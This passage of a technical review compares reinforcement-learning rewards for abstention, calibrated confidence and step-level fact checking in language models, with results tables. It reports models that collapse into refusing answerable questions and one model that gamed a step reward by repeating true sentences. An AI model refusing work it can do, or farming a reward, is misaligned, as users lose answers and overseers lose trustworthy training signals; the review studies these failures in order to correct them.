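A confidence threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of 9. Answering only above such a threshold is known as Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied in 1970 when a recognition system should decline to decide. A developer can also leave the penalty at 1 and change the reward for abstaining, $r$. Answering then has the higher expected reward when $2p-1>r$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct, so the threshold is $(1+r)/2$.

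Suppose a GRPO group contains one abstention and one error. A right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, so both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from this group. TruthRL's reward scores the abstention higher, which gives it an advantage of +1 and the error an advantage of −1.

| Outputs | Advantage, right-or-wrong reward | Advantage, TruthRL's reward |
|---|---|---|
| One right guess | +2.65 | +1.98 |
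| Four wrong guesses | −0.38 each | −0.90 each |
| Three abstentions | −0.38 each | +0.54 each |
| Average of the five guesses | +0.23 | −0.32 |

If four of the five guesses had been right, each abstention would have received −0.54. So the same abstention can be rewarded on a question the model usually gets wrong and penalized on one it usually gets right.

### Where TruthRL's errors went

Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents, and a language model graded the answers. For comparison, they ran the same training with a right-or-wrong reward. The percentages in the table are of all questions.

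| Model and test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no documents, average of four sets | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama, with documents, CRAG | None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | TruthRL | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

TruthRL mainly replaced Qwen's wrong answers with abstentions. Wrong answers fell by 48.5 points and right answers by 4.1, while abstentions rose by 52.6. The share of attempted questions that Qwen answered correctly rose from 27% before training to 59% after. Declining questions at random would have left that share unchanged, so the model chose well which ones to decline. Compared with right-or-wrong training, TruthRL produced 10.0 points fewer right answers and 57.7 points fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile if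 a wrong answer does more than about a sixth as much harm as a right answer does good.

Llama's result on CRAG is more than an exchange of right answers for fewer wrong ones, since its accuracy rose by 7.8 points while its errors fell by 24.1. New right answers account for about a third of the drop in errors, and abstentions for the rest. But the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy further, to 60.3%. The gain probably comes from learning to use the documents, which either reward would encourage. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the penalty again makes an exchange, lowering right answers by 3.7 points and wrong ones by 20.1.

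On CRAG's comparison questions, such as which of two things is larger, correct answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while abstentions rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%. Most of the drop in errors therefore came from more correct answers. Wei and colleagues do not report results for the right-or-wrong reward on these questions, so the penalty may not have caused the improvement.

A model also graded the reasoning. The reasoning's average score rose from 50.2 to 56.6, although training did not reward reasoning quality. Adding a reward for it raised the score to 59.1 at best and slightly reduced the margin of right answers over wrong ones.

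The three sets other than CRAG test whether the habit carries over to questions from other sources. If the model answered only when it was more than 50% likely to be right, the threshold it was trained on, at least half of its attempts should be correct. Without documents, Qwen was wrong in 26% of its attempts on CRAG, but in 52% on Natural Questions and 60% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. It abstained far more than before on the last two sets, but not enough to meet the threshold.

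GSM8K's mathematics problems test for the opposite fault, which is refusing anything unfamiliar. The Llama model trained with TruthRL refused 2.7% of them and got 84.6% right, compared with 83.0% before training. Supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" labels for questions the model had failed instead led it to refuse 91.3%.

### How closely models follow the threshold

Chow's rule applies to each question separately, so a model trained with a penalty of 9 should still answer the questions it is sure about. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with four penalties. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were correct, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

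| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to answer | Problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

The penalty mostly determined whether the model answered questions in the subject at all, rather than which ones it answered. At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training. At the two lowest penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate had been below the threshold. Only the run at 2.9 was somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in eight and 1% of the rest. That run kept answering because its accuracy rose past 75% within 40 training steps. At 9.4, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, and the model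 stopped answering before reaching 90%.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the reward for abstaining. It trained two models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. Each cell gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
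|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Granite answered about 45% of the questions correctly before training, and it began abstaining on most questions once the threshold passed that level. Qwen started at 65% and changed more gradually. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions is too large for that. TruthRL was less sensitive to the size of its abstention reward. On CRAG with documents, Llama abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 0 and +0.5, respectively.

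A reward for abstaining also has no effect if the model never abstains. On competition mathematics, untrained Granite abstained 0.03% of the time, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never did. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After further reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and right answers fell from 46% to 35%.

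GRPO can also cancel the chosen penalty, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If seven of eight outputs abstain and one is wrong, a penalty of 3 gives a mean reward of −0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.992, so the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. It would get the same advantage with a penalty of 1, and a lone right answer gets +2.65. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once answers are this rare, every penalty acts like a penalty of 1 and the threshold returns to 50%. A developer who set the penalty at 4.5, for a threshold of 82%, would then be training the model to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right. TruthRL is unaffected because its penalty is already 1. Bottman and Oblomkov avoided the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation.

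### Why refusal spreads to questions the model can answer

*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error can drive a model to abstain on every question early in training. At that stage, most groups of sampled outputs contain only errors and abstentions, and training on these groups makes abstaining more likely. Once every output in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops.

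Che and colleagues explain why the model stops answering easy questions too. If the model answers with probability $a$, the reward's effect on the decision to answer is proportional to $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when $a$ is 50% and about 0.001 when $a$ is 0.1%. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model should pull the model back to answering, but its effect is multiplied by the same factor, so both effects weaken as $a$ approaches zero. The collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average and the model decides whether to answer in much the same way for all questions. The many hard questions then lower the probability of answering the easy ones.

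In one experiment, researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of questions it mostly knew and questions it mostly didn't. On 500 of the easier questions, the median probability of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the facts. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median probability of answering stayed at 100%. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering just as fast and began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

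In these experiments, the model's first token had to commit it to answering or refusing, before any reasoning, and free-form refusals may behave differently. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because answering everything may have gained more points than it lost on its training data. That fits the runs with documents, where the right-or-wrong reward brought Llama to 60% on CRAG. It fits less well without documents, where Qwen reached only 35%. Answering everything would then have lost points overall, yet the TruthRL version still attempted a third of the questions.

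TruthRL led Llama to abstain on nearly every question in CRAG when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule. Llama answered 3.6% of the questions wrong and practically none right. A rule that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording lowers the measured chance of success, which probably pushed most questions below the threshold for answering.

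Several groups adjust the reward to prevent this. *TIAR* (2026) makes the reward for abstaining depend on how many of the model's attempts at the question succeed, from +1 if all fail, through 0 if half succeed, to −1 if all succeed. Abstaining still has a higher expected reward than answering exactly when the chance of success is below 50%, but the difference between the two is larger on both sides of that threshold, which discourages the model more strongly from refusing easy questions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), on agents that search for information, lowers the reward when too many outputs in a batch are refusals, since refusing is easier than carrying out a long search. *Abstain-R1* (2026) penalizes abstentions on questions known to be answerable. Without that penalty, the model was best at declining unanswerable questions but lost much of its accuracy on answerable ones. A penalty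 of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5.

### One model for many thresholds

A medical service and a trivia game need different thresholds for how confident a model should be before it answers, and stating the threshold in the prompt would be convenient. But Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found in *Honesty over Accuracy* that leading models at the time almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties.

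Training on stated thresholds has not easily solved this. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drew a random threshold $t$ for each training question, stated it in the prompt and penalized errors by $t/(1-t)$. Errors became rarer during training, but the refusal and hallucination rates did not depend on the stated threshold. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Mohamadi and colleagues' single model, trained with the penalty stated in the prompt, also responded weakly to it. Their separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better at high penalties than a cutoff applied from outside. The behavior these models learned on medical questions also carried over to a medical dataset they had not seen. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) proposes a method for teaching one model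 to follow any target it is given.

### REIN: abstain only if every attempt fails

In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reward abstention only on questions that seem beyond the model. They sample 16 outputs for each question. If any are correct, those get +1 and abstentions get −1. If none are correct, abstentions get +1. Wrong answers get 0 in both cases. A separate reward for correct answers has twice the weight of this one.

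This sets a much lower threshold than TruthRL's. Suppose the other 15 outputs all attempt an answer and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The abstention reward alone then favors abstaining when

$$2(1-p)^{15}-1>p,$$

which holds only if $p$ is below about 4%. The model should answer a question it gets right one time in ten, although nine of those ten answers will be wrong. Wei and colleagues had tried a related idea, rewarding abstention on questions the model had failed 256 times before training. It slightly worsened TruthRL's results, which they attribute to the list not keeping up with the model as it learned. REIN estimates the boundary afresh from each group.

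REIN also makes the model write a short reflection between its reasoning and its answer, judging whether its conclusion is reliable. The reflection earns +1 if the judgment is correct and −1 if not. Huang and colleagues trained on GSM8K alone and compared the result with their own rerun of TruthRL. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Instruction-tuned model | TruthRL | REIN |
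|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.4 / 16.6 / 0 | 80.6 / 12.1 / 7.3 | 85.0 / 8.8 / 6.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 49.8 / 50.2 / 0 | 48.7 / 36.3 / 15.0 | 50.9 / 32.6 / 16.5 |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 69.5 / 30.5 / 0 | 62.7 / 29.9 / 7.4 | 69.2 / 21.6 / 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 80.3 / 19.7 / 0 | 77.5 / 15.1 / 7.4 | 80.9 / 12.6 / 6.5 |

REIN gave fewer wrong answers than the instruction-tuned model on all four tests, with almost the same accuracy. Nearly all of the errors it avoided became abstentions. The pattern was the same in the two subjects outside mathematics. REIN also abstained more often on harder problems, from 3.2% of the time on the easiest level of competition problems to 31.8% on the hardest.

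The paper's headline result is a 58% to 72% reduction in a "hallucination proxy", which is the share of wrong draft conclusions that the model's reflection judged reliable, not the share of answers that were wrong. On GSM8K, adding only the reflection reward made the model a better judge of its drafts, cutting the proxy from 28% to 19%, but wrong answers fell only from 15.2% to 14.8% of all problems. Adding only the abstention reward cut wrong answers to 9.2%, so it accounted for most of the reduction in errors.

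Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model declined the right questions. They counted a question as beyond the model's ability if 64 further samples contained no right answer. By that standard, between 78% and 83% of the abstentions were justified, and the model declined between 66% and 73% of the questions it should have. The standard suits mathematics better than StrategyQA, whose questions have yes-or-no answers. A model that didn't know an answer would still guess right about half the time, so 64 failures indicate a firm mistaken belief rather than ignorance.

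### RLCR: scoring the stated confidence

An abstention hides how unsure the model was, and it commits everyone who uses the model to one threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model always answer and then state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in their method, RLCR, is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2.$$

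The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions such as a 30% chance of rain. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

$$p\big(1-(1-q)^2\big)-(1-p)\,q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals its probability $p$ of being right, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly. If it has a 30% chance of being right, stating 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.4 and stating 0 earns nothing. With honest confidence, the average reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by giving the answer most likely to be right.

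Some accuracy scores for confidence let a model earn more by deliberately answering wrongly. With the logarithmic score, an honest model that is 30% sure earns about −0.31 on average, while one that deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Even with the Brier score, the incentive to improve is weak on very hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 to the average reward, compared with 0.01 under a right-or-wrong reward. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than confidence.

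Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies paragraphs with each question. For two thirds of the training questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The calibration error here is based on the model's stated confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
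|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse on unfamiliar subjects, and RLCR made it much better. Training on mathematics gave a similar result. Calibration error on mathematics was 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.10 with RLCR. On five other tests, it was 0.49 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.25 with RLCR. Accuracy was nearly equal on mathematics but slightly lower with RLCR on the other tests (50.9% compared with 52.5%).

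RLCR does not reduce the number of wrong answers. The model still answered 38% of the HotpotQA questions incorrectly, about as many as with the ordinary reward. Whether those answers are hallucinations depends on whether the reader sees the model's confidence. A false date marked as 20% likely is not presented as fact, but it would be if the software showed the date without the percentage.

A developer who wants a model to abstain when its confidence is low has to choose a cutoff, and low calibration error does not guarantee that a cutoff will work. A model that stated 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated, but no cutoff could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. RLCR gave the right answer higher confidence in about 69% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer on HotpotQA, and in 68% on the other tests. The ordinary reward gave 50%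 on both, the same as chance. RLCR's confidence is therefore useful for filtering out wrong answers, but many would still pass a cutoff.

Before stating its confidence, the model writes an analysis of what might be wrong with its answer. Damani and colleagues tested whether this analysis helps by telling the RLCR model to leave it out. Calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on the other tests. Adding the analysis to the model trained with the ordinary reward lowered calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other tests. Reasoning about uncertainty helps, but the reward matters much more. The analysis more than doubles the length of the HotpotQA responses, and it cannot correct a mistake because it comes after the answer.

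On mathematics, the analyses were generic and rarely referred to specific steps of the solution. Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Che and colleagues argue that requiring the model to report its confidence also prevents the collapse into refusal, because the model can never refuse during training. On their mixture of easy and hard questions, this training raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69%. With a confidence cutoff applied afterward, the model answered about 80% of the easier questions, up from 47%, whereas the penalty had made it stop answering almost completely. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activations and did not test confidence stated in words.

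Stated confidence can also be inconsistent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, only one of which could be right, the RLCR-trained model's confidences added up to about 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar subjects they often added up to more than 1, so the model placed too much confidence in contradictory answers.

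## Checking each reasoning step against evidence

A reward for the final answer, or for the model's confidence in it, does not grade the reasoning. In the Mozart example, the reward for the correct answer therefore also reinforced the two invented dates. A step reward instead grades individual sentences of the reasoning, usually by comparing them with a document.

### How FSPO scores a sentence

Li and Ng's method, FSPO, trains on questions that come with Wikipedia passages, but gives the model only the question. After the model writes its reasoning and answer, software splits the reasoning into sentences $z_1,\dots,z_N$, and a separate checking model, HHEM-2.1, compares each sentence with the passages. The score $r(z_j)$ is +1 if the passages support the sentence, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, which is usually the case for remarks such as "Wait".

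The reward for the whole output adds the average sentence score to the usual 1 or 0 for the answer:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r(z_j)$$

GRPO turns this reward into an advantage $A$. FSPO then reverses the sign of the advantage for some sentences. A token in sentence $z_j$ gets

$$\hat A=\begin{cases}-A & \text{if } A>0 \text{ and } r(z_j)=-1\\ -A & \text{if } A<0 \text{ and } r(z_j)=+1\\ \phantom{-}A & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

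Suppose an output has the right answer and three reasoning sentences, one supported, one neutral and one contradicted. The sentence scores average 0, so the reward is 1. If the other three outputs in the group have wrong answers and sentence scores that also average 0, this output's advantage is +1.73. The supported and neutral sentences keep +1.73, but the contradicted one gets −1.73, even though the answer is right.

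The rule changes the Mozart example a lot. The table covers the case where each output contains one reasoning sentence per date and the passages give both dates.

| Output | Answer | Reward | Advantage of the output | Mozart's death | Schubert's birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 (right) | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.58 | 1790: −0.58 | 1796: −0.58 |
| 2 | 7 (wrong) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.58 | 1791: +0.58 | 1798: −0.58 |
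| 3 | 4 (wrong) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.58 | 1791: +0.58 | 1795: −0.58 |
| 4 | 5 (wrong) | 0 + 1 = 1 | +1.73 | 1791: +1.73 | 1797: +1.73 |

Training makes every true date more likely and every false one less likely. But the reversal applies only to reasoning sentences, so the answer keeps its output's advantage. In this group, training also makes the wrong answer, 5, more likely and the right answer, 6, less likely.

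Li and Ng argue that sentence scores let a model learn even when all its answers are wrong. This works if some outputs contain more supported sentences than others. If every output repeats the same falsehood, all the advantages are still zero, so reversing their signs has no effect.

### FSPO's results

Li and Ng trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require combining facts from several passages. They also trained the models on about 8,500 mathematics problems, using an ordinary right-or-wrong reward for these. Each run took about 24 hours on four H100 processors. The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

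| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 38.2 → 58.4 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 26.4 → 41.1 |
| HaluEval-QA | 48.0 → 83.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 36.7 → 67.1 |
| HalluQA | 39.5 → 52.0 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 12.2 → 42.0 |
| GSM8K | 65.2 → 89.5 | 73.2 → 89.4 | 77.5 → 86.2 |
| MATH-500 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains are large, but the starting scores are suspiciously low, as they were in Li and Ng's comparison of existing models. Huang and colleagues measured 83.4% on GSM8K for the instruction-tuned Qwen model, ten points more than Li and Ng did. Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to finish its outputs and put answers in the right format, which any reinforcement learning would encourage.

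A comparison with plain GRPO on the same data can separate the two effects. Li and Ng ran one with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, and FSPO stayed ahead on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training. FSPO also beat a version that used the combined reward without reversing any signs, so the reversal seems to help. But they plotted these comparisons only as curves and did not include TruthfulQA, so it is unclear how much of the 20-point rise on that benchmark came from checking sentences.

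HaluEval-QA is also a weak test of whether the benefit generalizes. Its developers, who include Li, appear to have drawn its questions from HotpotQA, one of FSPO's two training sources. Li and Ng do not mention removing any overlap. Plain GRPO was trained on the same questions, so familiarity with them cannot fully explain FSPO's lead, but the lead may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

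Another group's results give some reason to doubt that it does. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three other models with both FSPO and plain GRPO. With two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, FSPO beat GRPO by 3.2 and 3.6 points on HaluEval but trailed it by 0.9 and 5.4 points on TruthfulQA. With Llama-3-8B, FSPO trailed by 0.9 points on HaluEval and led by 0.9 on TruthfulQA. Its advantage was most consistent on HotpotQA's own test questions, which are like those in training, and it led there by about a point with all three models.

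### KnowRL's errors became refusals

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, check units smaller than sentences. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and compares each with passages retrieved from a knowledge base. For example, it splits "Mozart, who was born in Salzburg, died in 1791" into two facts. The factuality reward is the share of facts that the passages support. The output also receives +1 or −1 for its format, and a further +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer.

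KnowRL gives every token in an output the same advantage, unlike FSPO, so a false statement in a generally good output still becomes more likely. If the other rewards are equal, KnowRL's answer reward favors answering only when the model is more than 67% confident, compared with 50% for TruthRL.

Ren and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations of these rewards and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese counterpart. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

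| Rewards used in training | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 1.7 / 78.0 / 20.3 | 6.0 / 68.3 / 25.7 |
| Format | 2.0 / 74.0 / 24.0 | 5.7 / 74.3 / 20.0 |
| Format and factuality | 2.0 / 80.7 / 17.3 | 7.3 / 75.3 / 17.3 |
| Format and answer | 2.0 / 60.7 / 37.3 | 4.0 / 41.0 / 55.0 |
| All three (KnowRL) | 1.7 / 57.7 / 40.7 | 6.7 / 58.3 / 35.0 |

KnowRL cut wrong answers on SimpleQA by 20 percentage points, and all of them became refusals. The model got five of the 300 questions right both before and after training. Training with only the format and answer rewards, without any fact checking, produced nearly the same reduction. Adding the factuality reward removed nine more wrong answers on SimpleQA but added 52 wrong answers on the Chinese test.

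Rewarding factuality without also rewarding correct answers led to more errors than rewarding format alone. A model can earn the factuality reward by making true statements before giving a wrong answer, and refusing earns it no reward. When Ren and colleagues kept all three rewards but scored a refusal at −1, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA returned to 78.7%.

The same model, retrained with TruthRL, which does not check reasoning, gave wrong answers to 61.0% of the SimpleQA questions. A second model gave fewer wrong answers with TruthRL (56.0%) than with KnowRL (60.3%). The factuality reward may be more useful for reasoning than for recall. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the version trained with rewards for format and factuality scored 47.5%, up from 40.9% before training, while full KnowRL scored 36.9%.

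### Small models with the document in the prompt

In FSPO and KnowRL, the model has to recall facts that only the checker can look up. FaithRL, the method in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026), instead gives the model a document and trains it to say only what the document supports. It is for reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, which often misread the text they are given. On a set of questions about news articles, the article supported 67% of the answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, but only 6% of the model's reasoning texts contained no unsupported sentences.

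If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1. Unlike FSPO, this scheme penalizes the true dates in the fourth Mozart output.

The second part of the method compares two continuations of the same opening. When HHEM-2.1 flags a sentence, the software cuts the output just before that sentence and has the model write a new continuation. If the original output receives a reward of −1 and the new one +1, the shared opening averages 0, so the difference in reward applies only to the text after the cut. The new continuation received a higher reward than the original in 66% to 83% of cases, depending on the model.

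The table compares the methods on five question sets. The first number in each cell is accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer, and the second is the percentage of answers that another model judged faithful to the document.

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 66.2 | 60.2 / 81.3 | 69.3 / 90.1 |
| Plain GRPO | 38.7 / 77.3 | 63.7 / 80.0 | 69.9 / 81.8 |
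| FSPO | 54.2 / 69.5 | 61.5 / 81.7 | 69.5 / 90.2 |
| Nie and colleagues' FaithRL | 62.3 / 79.8 | 65.1 / 83.5 | 73.7 / 91.5 |

The reasoning improved as well. Among correct answers from the distilled model on the news questions, the share of hallucinated sentences in the reasoning fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. The judge was a different model from the one that supplied the rewards, so the drop is unlikely to be an artifact of the checker. Plain GRPO made the reasoning less faithful, even as the answers became more faithful.

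Most of the gain in faithful answers seems to come from the second attempts. Without them, the distilled model still received a score for every sentence, but its answers were faithful 67.2% of the time, barely more than the 66.2% before training. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, though.

Nie and colleagues also found an output that exploited the step reward. Asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, the model repeatedly stated, in slightly different words, that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*. It mentioned both birth dates but never compared them. Almost every sentence was true and could earn +1. To discourage this, the researchers subtract a further 0.2 each time a sentence closely repeats the same earlier one, so the fifth repetition earns nothing.

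The checker, HHEM-2.1, also makes mistakes. Students labeled each sentence of the reasoning in 200 of the distilled model's responses, and measured against their labels, the checker had 86% precision and 83% recall. If these figures refer to unsupported sentences, about one flag in seven was wrong and the checker missed about one unsupported sentence in six. Under FSPO's rule, a wrong flag in a rewarded output makes a true sentence less likely. Pan and colleagues point out that a policy in training produces text increasingly unlike the examples a reward model learned from, so the checker's errors may also become more frequent as training continues.

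The extra checking made training faster for Qwen3-1.7B but slower for the distilled model. Training Qwen3-1.7B took 29 processor-hours with the checking, compared with 36 for plain GRPO, because the model's outputs averaged 231 tokens instead of 1,805. Training the distilled model took 33 hours with the checking, compared with 24 for plain GRPO.

### Rewarding only the steps that are needed

A sentence can also be true and new but irrelevant to the question. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a different method, also called *FaithRL*, that gives credit only for steps that use the evidence needed for the answer. A checker compares each step with that evidence, so the method needs a dataset in which the evidence is already marked.

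The result determines which sentences the update affects. If an output has a positive advantage, the update makes only its supported steps more likely, and if the advantage is negative, it makes only the unsupported steps less likely. The true dates in the fourth Mozart output would therefore not become less likely, and the false dates in the first would not become more likely. FSPO would reverse the sign of the advantage for these dates, making the true ones more likely and the false ones less likely.

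The reward for an answer depends on the model's accuracy before training. If the model started with a share $x_0$ of right answers and $y_0$ of wrong ones, a right answer receives $y_0$, a wrong one receives $-x_0$, and an unnecessary refusal receives 0. The expected reward for answering is therefore positive when the chance of being right exceeds $x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. For a model that starts with 59% right and 16% wrong, this threshold is about 79%.

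Gui and colleagues trained on questions that came with documents, and some questions were missing a document needed to answer them. They tested on three datasets of the same kind. The table gives the average percentages of correct and wrong responses. Declining an unanswerable question counts as correct, and the remaining responses are refusals to answer answerable questions.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
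|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 | 67.8 / 16.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 80.7 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 14.4 |
| FSPO | 73.0 / 11.8 | 66.0 / 18.3 |
| KnowRL | 78.7 / 17.7 | 75.8 / 20.1 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 | 82.2 / 9.3 |
| Gui and colleagues' FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 7.3 |

With Qwen, FSPO and KnowRL both did worse than plain GRPO. With Llama, FSPO made fewer errors than GRPO but also gave fewer correct responses. Gui and colleagues attribute these results to rewarding steps that are true but irrelevant. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate this effect from the methods' other differences, and researchers seldom tune a rival method as carefully as their own.

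Most of the method's reduction in wrong responses came from the new answer reward, as in KnowRL. With Qwen, that reward alone cut wrong responses from 14.4% to 8.8%, but it also lowered correct ones from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding the step check reduced wrong responses further, to 7.3%, and brought correct ones back up to 82.4%.

The step check had a much larger effect on the reasoning. The share of steps that the evidence supported rose from 51% to 83% during training, but it hardly changed under GRPO or TruthRL. The whole procedure took about 14% more processor time than plain GRPO.

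### When the evidence is silent

Suppose a passage gives the year of Schubert's birth but not the place. The model might write that Schubert was born in Vienna, which is true, or in Prague, which is false. None of these evidence checks can distinguish the two claims. FSPO scores both as 0, KnowRL counts both as unsupported, and Nie and colleagues' method gives both −1.

The penalty makes sense if the model is supposed to rely only on the document, but it would discourage correct recall in a model that answers from memory. By contrast, FSPO's neutral score lets an invented birthplace in a rewarded output keep the positive advantage if the passages don't mention it. Training can therefore reinforce such inventions while reducing those that the passages contradict. Li and Ng report an average factuality score, which would not reveal this shift.

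Often there is no suitable document to check a step against. Li and Ng used no evidence for their mathematics problems, and Gui and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on datasets in which the evidence is marked.

### Checking a step against the model's other attempts

Hu and colleagues check each step without documents by comparing it with the other outputs that GRPO has already sampled for the same question. In their method, SSC-GRPO, the model itself judges whether another output supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Each judgment has a weight of 0.8 if the other output's answer is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. If three outputs with right answers support a step and four with wrong answers contradict it, the step's score is 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2, or 1.6, even though more outputs contradict it than support it.

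The score only adjusts the size of the update. In an output with an advantage of +1.73, a step one standard deviation more consistent than average gets +1.82, and one equally far below average gets +1.64. No adjustment can exceed 20%, and the sign never changes. Training collapsed when Hu and colleagues removed these limits.

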